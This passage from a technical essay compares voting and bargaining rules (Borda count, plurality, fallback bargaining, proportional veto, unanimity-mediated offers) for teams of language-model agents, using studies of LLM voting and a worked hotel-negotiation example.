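Zhao, Wang and Peng also looked at the options below the winner. Borda was among the best rules at keeping wrong answers out of the top places, and plurality was weak at this. This fits the earlier result that Borda makes it easier for a group to block a bad option. But plurality held up well when random voters replaced some of the agents.

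### Rankings from one model, and votes after a debate

A single model can also vote with itself. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer wins. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) instead asked for a ranking of possible answers each time. They collected eight responses per question from ten models on six tasks. A Borda count of the rankings had a higher average accuracy than plurality with every model, with gains ranging from 0.2 points for GPT-4 to 4.9 for GPT-3.5.

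However, the two rules didn't count the same ballots. Plurality used separate responses that each gave only one answer, so some of the gain may come from asking the model to compare several answers. One of the study's tests, on a set of factual questions, supports this. The ranked method already did better when each response listed only one answer, and a Borda count of one-answer lists is the same as plurality. Accuracy rose further as the lists grew longer, so the lower-ranked answers may have helped too.

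Wang and colleagues also tried two other ways of counting rankings. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places. The other gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Both had higher average accuracy than Borda with each of the ten models, but by at most 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that the lower places contain some information, but that Borda's equally spaced points give them too much weight.

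In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three agents discuss a question before they vote. With Llama 3 8B, teams were more accurate on four of six tasks when each agent named one favourite, and on the other two when the agents ranked the solutions. The ranked rule picks the solution that is consistently placed highest, which resembles the Borda count but may differ from it. Each accuracy figure is an average of only three runs, and on three of the tasks the gap between the two rules is smaller than the standard deviation of the ranked results.

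Kaesberg and colleagues also let agents approve as many answers as they liked. This led to no decision in 59% of cases, because agents often approved everything. SSV may have a similar problem with language models, because a model with no aspiration level might accept every offer.

### When do the lower places help?

On questions with a right answer, rankings help most when agents that don't rank it first tend to rank it second. Suppose a question has four options, and each agent independently has a 40% chance of ranking the right answer first and a 20% chance of ranking each wrong answer first. Plurality's accuracy depends only on these first choices, but Borda's also depends on where the remaining agents rank the right answer.

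The table shows how many points per agent the right answer gains on any one wrong answer, both when these agents always put the right answer second and when they order everything below first place at random.

| Rule | Where agents that miss the right answer put it | Average lead | Variance | Team size needed, relative to plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Makes no difference | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 |
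| Borda | Always second | 1.2 | 1.63 | About 1/12 |
| Borda | At random below first place | 0.4 | 3.44 | About 1.5 |

For large teams, the size needed to reach a given reliability is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average lead. If the right answer is always at least second, Borda needs a twelfth as many agents as plurality. If the lower places are random, Borda needs about 50% more agents than plurality, because every ballot adds noise to the scores. Zhao, Wang and Peng saw a similar effect in their experiments, where Borda took a few more agents than other rules to reach its best accuracy.

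Borda can also succeed where plurality fails however large the team is. Suppose there are three options, and the agents divide as follows:

| Option | First | Second | Last | Average Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 35% | 55% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Tempting wrong answer | 40% | 15% | 45% | 0.95 |
| Other wrong answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0.80 |

As the team grows, plurality becomes almost certain to pick the tempting wrong answer, and Borda becomes almost certain to pick the right one. Borda succeeds because the agents that miss the right answer disagree about which wrong answer is best but mostly rank the right answer second. If 60% of all the agents ranked the tempting answer first and the right answer second, and the rest did the reverse, Borda would also pick the tempting answer.

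In early experiments, teams of programs that play the board game Go voted on each move. Marcolino reports in *Unleashing the Power of Multi-agent Voting Teams* that plurality beat ranked rules at first, because the programs were built to find one good move and their rankings of the other moves were noisy. In 2014, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues introduced a better way to get rankings in *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*. They ran each program several times on the same position and ranked the moves by how often the program chose them. With rankings based on ten runs, Borda won significantly more games than plurality (p < 0.007).

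Language models rank options inconsistently, as Zhao, Wang and Peng note, so each agent might also need ten runs. That would take roughly ten times as much compute as a single run per agent.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Neither rule does much to correct an error that most of the team shares. In Jiang and colleagues' model, each program has a biased view of a game position, and random variation then changes its vote. Copies of one program share the same bias, so adding copies averages out only the random variation. Jiang and colleagues prove that a team of copies chooses the wrong move in some fixed share of positions, however many copies it has. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a large team of different programs chooses the right move in almost every position. Both results apply to plurality and the Borda count.

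Giving agents different prompts doesn't seem to make them very different. In the diagnosis study, Chen and colleagues added another agent with a neutral prompt and looked at cases where both it and the team's plurality vote were wrong. In those cases, the agent picked the same wrong disease as the team 59% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. If errors were spread evenly over the 48 wrong diseases, this would happen about 2% of the time. But some diseases are easy to confuse, so even agents with nothing in common would share some errors.

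Chen and colleagues then had the same models reason in the other direction, from each disease to the symptoms it would cause. When this method and the team were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 20% to 41% of the time. The method was less accurate on its own, which may partly explain why its errors were more scattered. Combining it with the agents' probabilities still beat the best of the seven voting rules by 0.6 to 1.6 points with every model, so adding a new source of evidence helped more reliably than switching from plurality to Borda.

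Discussion can also make agents' errors more alike. *L-MAD* (2026) compares two ways for agents to answer legal questions, voting and debating until they reach consensus. Voting did better with small models of about 8 billion parameters, because agents that had to reach consensus often adopted the first or dominant argument even when it was flawed. Consensus was generally better with models of 30 billion parameters or more.

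In all three studies that counted the same ballots under both rules, every voting team ran on a single model. This may be one reason the rules differ so little. If most agents have the same first choice, both rules usually pick it.

### A weighted Borda count for stakeholders

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) is closer to the friends' problem because its voters have different interests. It describes a system for decisions with several stakeholders, such as where to build infrastructure. A language model drafts strategies, simulated stakeholders rank them, and the system keeps and revises the best ones over five generations. Each strategy's score is the sum of the Borda points that stakeholders give it, weighted by each stakeholder's influence.

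In 30 synthetic scenarios, *Lark* scored an average of 29.4 out of 50, compared with 27.0 for a version that replaced the Borda count with simple averaging. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 1.7 to 3.1. This is some evidence for the Borda count over simple averaging, but the researchers didn't test plurality. The scores came from a language model that judged qualities such as feasibility, clarity and whether a strategy addressed the stakeholders' concerns, so they don't show how highly each stakeholder ranked the final strategy.

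Tanugula and colleagues say that the weighted Borda count is robust to strategic manipulation. The earlier vote in which two agents moved X to last place is a counterexample. Unequal weights can make manipulation easier, because a stakeholder with as much influence as those two agents combined could have the same effect with a single false ranking. Agents that represent real people might have a reason to lie, even if simulated stakeholders may not.

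The system's measure of consensus is also backwards. It divides the standard deviation of the strategies' Borda scores by their mean, and Tanugula and colleagues interpret a lower value as stronger consensus. But if two equally influential stakeholders rank three strategies in opposite orders, all three score 1 and the measure is 0. If the two agree completely, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the measure is about 0.82.

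### What accuracy can tell a team with different wishes

Accuracy results are useful to a negotiation team because they show that some models often fail to return complete rankings, that the lower places can be noisy, and that agents running on the same model may vote alike. The results also apply directly to predicting whether the hotel will accept an offer, and suggest that the choice between Borda and plurality will make little difference to how often the prediction is right.

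They can't show which rule is fairer to the members. In the earlier vote on X, Y and Z, two of the five agents ranked X last. If the options are diagnoses, those rankings are evidence against X, and the two agents lose nothing if X turns out to be right. But if the options are hotel offers, choosing X gives two friends their last choice, and no later discovery can prove their preferences wrong.

Similar votes also mean different things in the two settings. Five agents that repeat one model's mistake provide little more evidence than one agent. But if three friends all want a cheap room, the team has no reason to count their wishes as one.

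Zhao, Wang and Peng acknowledge that questions with right answers are an imperfect test of collective decisions, and suggest building a benchmark that measures how well a decision represents the agents' preferences. Such a benchmark could give each agent private utilities, count the same ballots under Borda and plurality, and record the lowest utility any agent gets from each winner and how many agents would accept it.

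## Which rules give a guarantee of agreement that can be stated exactly?

Under the Borda count, the joint offer may satisfy only the agent that proposed it. Other rules guarantee more: a minimum utility for every agent, a minimum place in every agent's ranking, a veto for groups, a minimum number of acceptances, or the support of a majority. Some of these guarantees conflict, so a team has to choose among them.

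### Building an offer one issue at a time

In Full Unanimity Mediated (FUM), the agents don't vote on finished proposals. The mediator builds a single offer in each round, as Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues describe:

1. The mediator puts the issues in order, starting with the one it thinks matters least to the hotel.
2. It asks each agent which value of the first issue would bring that agent as close as possible to its aspiration level.
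3. It sets the issue to the most demanding answer, such as the lowest price.
4. It shows the agents the partial offer, and any agent that has reached its aspiration level drops out for the round.
5. It repeats this for the next issue with the remaining agents. Once everyone has dropped out, it sets any issues that are left to the hotel's preferred values.

Here is round 10 of the Rome example, in which every friend demands 0.60. The table assumes the mediator has guessed the hotel's priorities correctly.

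| Issue | Agent 1 needs | Agent 2 needs | Agent 3 needs | Mediator sets | Utilities so far (agents 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 210 dollars | 210 dollars | 210 dollars | 210 dollars | 0.50, 0.25, 0.30 |
| Bar discount | 5.7% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.85, 0.50, 0.45 |
| Days until payment | satisfied | 12 | 30 | 30 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 |
| Cancellation fee | satisfied | satisfied | 120 dollars | 120 dollars | 0.92, 0.80, 0.60 |

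All three friends prefer this offer to B, the Borda winner, which gives them 0.49, 0.60 and 0.51. The hotel also prefers it, by 0.40 to 0.39, because the friends get most of what they want on issues that matter less to the hotel.

The order of the issues doesn't affect the guarantee, but it matters a lot to the hotel. If the mediator had used the reverse order, each friend would still get at least 0.60, but the offer would be worth only 0.08 to the hotel.

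Even the right order doesn't produce the best possible offer. Agent 3 asks for the latest payment date, which raises its own utility by only 0.05 and lowers the hotel's by 0.25. If the offer instead set payment on signing and a fee of 90 dollars, every friend would still get at least 0.60, and the hotel would get 0.55.

### Why every agent reaches its aspiration level

The proof follows one agent through the list of issues. There are two possibilities each time the mediator asks it for a value:

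- The agent can reach s_i(t) on this issue. It asks for the value it needs, and the mediator sets that value or a better one.
- The agent can't reach s_i(t) yet. It asks for the best possible value and gets it, since no answer can be more demanding.

If the agent has not reached s_i(t) before the last issue, it has the best value on every earlier issue. The best value on the last issue would then bring its utility to 1, and s_i(t) is never above 1, so the agent can reach s_i(t). Issues that the mediator sets after the agent drops out cannot lower its utility.

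The proof works only if a more demanding answer from one agent is never worse for another. This is true of price, because all the friends want it low. If they disagree about the district, no answer is the most demanding for everyone, and any choice could fail to meet someone's requirements.

The agents also have to answer honestly. A member secretly working for the hotel could do little damage by asking for a high price, because the mediator would use the lowest price requested. But a member who wanted the talks to fail could demand the best value on every issue, and the team would then keep making offers worth nothing to the hotel. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues recommend FUM only for teams that are very sure they have no such member.

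FUM's unanimity means only that the proposal meets each agent's demand at the time. In the Rome example, it guarantees each friend a utility of 0.60 in round 10 but only 0.20, the reservation utility, at the deadline. Still, FUM never leaves a friend worse off than if the talks had failed, whereas the Borda count can.

### Issues on which members want different things

*Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* adds a Borda vote to FUM. In its hotel example, all the travellers want a low price and a low cancellation fee, but they have unpredictable preferences on meals, room type, payment method, the view and a free extra. These five issues allow 4,200 combinations.

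Before the talks, each agent privately gives the mediator a list of the combinations that would leave that agent below its reservation utility even at the price and fee best for it. The mediator bans every listed combination. In each round, the agents propose allowed combinations, the Borda count picks one, and the mediator uses FUM to set the price and fee.

Suppose price and fee together make up 0.4 of an agent's weight, and its reservation utility is 0.5. A combination of the other issues worth 0.05 to the agent can give it at most 0.45, so the agent puts it on its list of unacceptable combinations. A combination worth 0.15 can give it 0.55, so it stays available. If it wins the vote while the agent is demanding 0.8, the agent asks for the best price and fee and ends up with 0.55.

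The extended model therefore guarantees each agent its reservation utility, but not its aspiration level. If the lists cover all the combinations, this guarantee leaves the team with nothing to propose, and the mediator could then advise the team not to negotiate.

### Moving down the rankings together

*Fallback bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) describes a procedure of the same name in which the agents only need to rank the offers. Each agent starts with a list containing only its first choice. All the agents then add their second choices, then their third, and so on, until some offer is on every list.

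Suppose four agents rank three offers A, B, C and a fifth ranks them B, C, A. A wins the Borda count with 8 points to B's 6, although one agent ranks it last. Under fallback bargaining, A is on four agents' lists after the first step and B is on one. After the second step, B is on all five lists while A is still on four, so B wins and no agent gets its last choice.

If the procedure stops after d places, every agent ranks the winner in its top d, and no offer has a higher worst ranking. After d places, each of the n agents has left m − d of the m offers off its list, so together they have left off at most n(m − d) different offers. If that is less than m, at least one offer is on every list, so the procedure has stopped. With five agents and six offers, it therefore stops by fifth place, and nobody gets their last choice. With five agents and five offers, each offer could be a different agent's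 last choice, in which case the procedure would run to the end and guarantee nothing.

The same limit applies to rules that let each agent strike out options. In *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021), each of n agents choosing among p options gets (p − 1)/n vetoes, rounded down. With five agents, each gets one veto if there are six options and none if there are five.

Fallback bargaining can give a single agent a lot of power. In the example, four of the five agents prefer A to B, but the rule picks B, as the fifth prefers. Agents also don't necessarily accept an offer that they all rank well. In case 1 of the earlier example with offers P to T, fallback bargaining picks Q, which all five agents rank third or higher but only one accepts.

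Brams and Kilgour note that the procedure can also stop before everyone agrees. If three agents were enough, A would win at the first step. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, study the version that stops when at least half of the voters have the same option on their lists. They assume that voters and options are points in a common space and that each voter prefers nearer options. The winner's total distance from the voters is then at most five times the smallest total for any option.

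### A veto in proportion to a group's size

Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a group should be able to block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, give an exact condition. To check whether a group can block an offer, count that offer and every other offer that at least one member ranks below it. The group blocks the offer if

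(number of offers counted)/m < (size of the group)/n.

The offers that no group blocks form the proportional veto core, and Moulin proved that at least one such offer always exists. When n agents choose among m offers, a group of k agents can veto mk/n offers, rounded up, minus one (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020, *Computing the proportional veto core*). With five agents and five offers, two agents can veto one offer and three can veto two.

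The following votes compare this rule with Borda and fallback bargaining. A beats both other offers by majority in each vote.

| Rankings in a team of five | Borda winner | Fallback winner | Proportional veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A B C, one B C A | A | B | A |
| Three A B C, two C B A | A | B | B |
| Three A B C, two B C A | B | B | B |

In the first vote, one agent is too small a group to block A. In the second, the two agents who rank A last are 2/5 of the team, while A is only 1/3 of the offers, so they block A. The three who rank C last block C in the same way. This leaves only B, the compromise, although the Borda count picks A.

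Proportional veto therefore protects smaller groups than the Borda count does. Kondratev and Nesterov show that a group that agrees on the worst offer can always block it under proportional veto if it makes up more than 1/m of the team, whereas under Borda it needs more than half. Proportional veto also protects groups that share several favourites. In the earlier example with offers E to J, the three agents who wanted a low price could block H, which the Borda count might pick, and the core would contain only E, F and G.

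A single agent can never block an offer in the hotel protocol, because there are at most as many offers as agents. Ianovski and Kondratev describe an older procedure by Dennis Mueller that solves this by adding the status quo to the voters' proposals. Each voter in turn strikes out the remaining option it likes least, so exactly one option is left, and it is nobody's last choice. The friends could use their last joint offer as the extra option. However, the order in which agents strike out options can change the result.

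Ianovski and Kondratev propose "veto by consumption" to avoid this. Each offer starts with a capacity of 1, and each agent uses up its own lowest-ranked remaining offer, all at the same speed. The last offer to run out wins, and it is always in the core. In the second vote above, C runs out first, then A, so B wins. Ties are still possible.

Such a rule is useful because the core is often large. In Ianovski and Kondratev's simulations with random rankings, the core contained an average of 66% of the options with five voters and five options. A team could also hold a Borda vote among the offers in the core.

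*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) turns the core into a measure of agreement and uses it to choose among statements written by AI. Three agents out of five can normally block H if they all prefer more than 40% of the offers to it. In this case they all prefer 60%, so the requirement would have to rise by 20 percentage points to stop them from blocking H. This increase, 0.2, is H's "critical ε", and an offer in the core has a critical ε of 0. In tests with simulated preferences, plurality could pick statements with a large critical ε.

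Near-copies of a proposal can weaken the veto. Suppose two of five agents rank P fourth and a slightly worse copy of P fifth among five proposals. Together they can block only one proposal, so they block the copy, and P stays in the core unless another group blocks it.

### Requiring a minimum number of acceptances

A team can also keep the Borda count but first remove every offer with too few acceptances. In case 1 of the example with offers P to T, three agents accept P, and each other offer has only one acceptance. With a floor of three acceptances, only P remains, so the team sends P instead of the Borda winner, Q. With a floor of five, no offer remains.

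A floor of f guarantees that at least f agents reach their aspiration level, but it doesn't protect the others. Agents 4 and 5 both rank P last and could block it under proportional veto, so proportional veto excludes the only proposal that the floor allows on the same ballots.

Only a floor of one acceptance is certain to leave an offer, because each agent might accept only its own proposal. The mediator could instead set the floor at the highest acceptance count in each round. This would work like SSV, except that the Borda count would break ties instead of a random draw.

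If no offer meets a fixed floor, the agents can lower their demands and try again. Keeping earlier proposals on the mediator's list helps, because more agents accept offers such as B in the Rome example as demands fall. A high floor can still use up the team's time, so the team needs a default for when no offer passes, such as repeating its last joint offer or lowering the floor by one.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* gives an example of how much the default can matter. Three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second group's representative asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, but the first representative proposed one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so all three groups got the default. The second representative could veto a plan that gave its group less than the default, but couldn't use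 the veto to bring a better plan to a vote.

FUM avoids this problem when all members want each issue to move in the same direction, because the mediator can then always build an offer that satisfies every member, though the hotel may still refuse it.

The mediator can apply a floor without learning every agent's view of every offer. It asks the agents for a yes or no on each offer in order of Borda score, and stops at the first offer with enough yes votes to reach the floor. With the floor of three, it would ask about Q and get one yes, then ask about P and get three.

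### Guaranteeing the majority's choice

Black's rule is guaranteed to choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and it uses the Borda count only when there is none.

Recursive Borda elimination gives the same guarantee by removing low-scoring offers and recounting the points. Goto and Nakada compare three versions:

- The Baldwin rule removes the offer with the lowest Borda score.
- The Nanson rule removes all offers with average or lower scores.
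- The strict Nanson rule removes only those below average.

A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so none of these rules can remove it. It still beats every remaining offer after others are eliminated, so the same argument applies to each recount. Goto and Nakada credit John Smith (1973) with showing that, among rules that award points by place, only the Borda count gives this guarantee when used for elimination.

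In the earlier vote on X, Y and Z, all three versions remove Z, and X then beats Y by three votes to two. They would also remove Y′, the copy that let Y win in the example of steering the vote by copying an offer.

But the two agents who rank X last could block it under proportional veto. No rule can guarantee both the Condorcet winner and the proportional veto, because in this vote X is the Condorcet winner but the proportional veto requires Y.

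When there is no Condorcet winner, the three elimination rules may pick different offers, or all the offers may tie. A mediator program can recount the ballots instantly, but election officials have found recounting a burden. Marquette, Michigan, stopped using an elimination rule in 1933 partly because the count was so complex.

### The guarantees side by side

The guarantees below assume that agents answer honestly.

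| Rule | Exact guarantee | Information needed | If no offer qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUM | Every agent gets at least s_i(t) | The value each unsatisfied agent needs on each issue, and a shared direction on every issue | This can't happen |
| FUM with a Borda vote on unpredictable issues | Every agent gets at least its reservation utility | Lists of unacceptable combinations, rankings of the proposed ones, and the values agents need on the other issues | The team doesn't negotiate |
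| Fallback bargaining | Every agent ranks the winner in its top d places, with d as small as possible | Rankings | This can't happen, but d may include last place |
| Proportional veto | A group larger than l/m of the team can block any l offers that all its members rank in the last l places | Rankings | This can't happen, but several offers may remain |
| Floor of f acceptances, then Borda | At least f agents get s_i(t) | Rankings and acceptances | Agents lower their demands, or the team uses a default |
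| Black's rule | The Condorcet winner wins if there is one | Rankings | The Borda winner wins |
| Recursive Borda elimination | The Condorcet winner wins if there is one | Rankings, or the vote counts from all two-way comparisons | The last offer left wins, or several tie |
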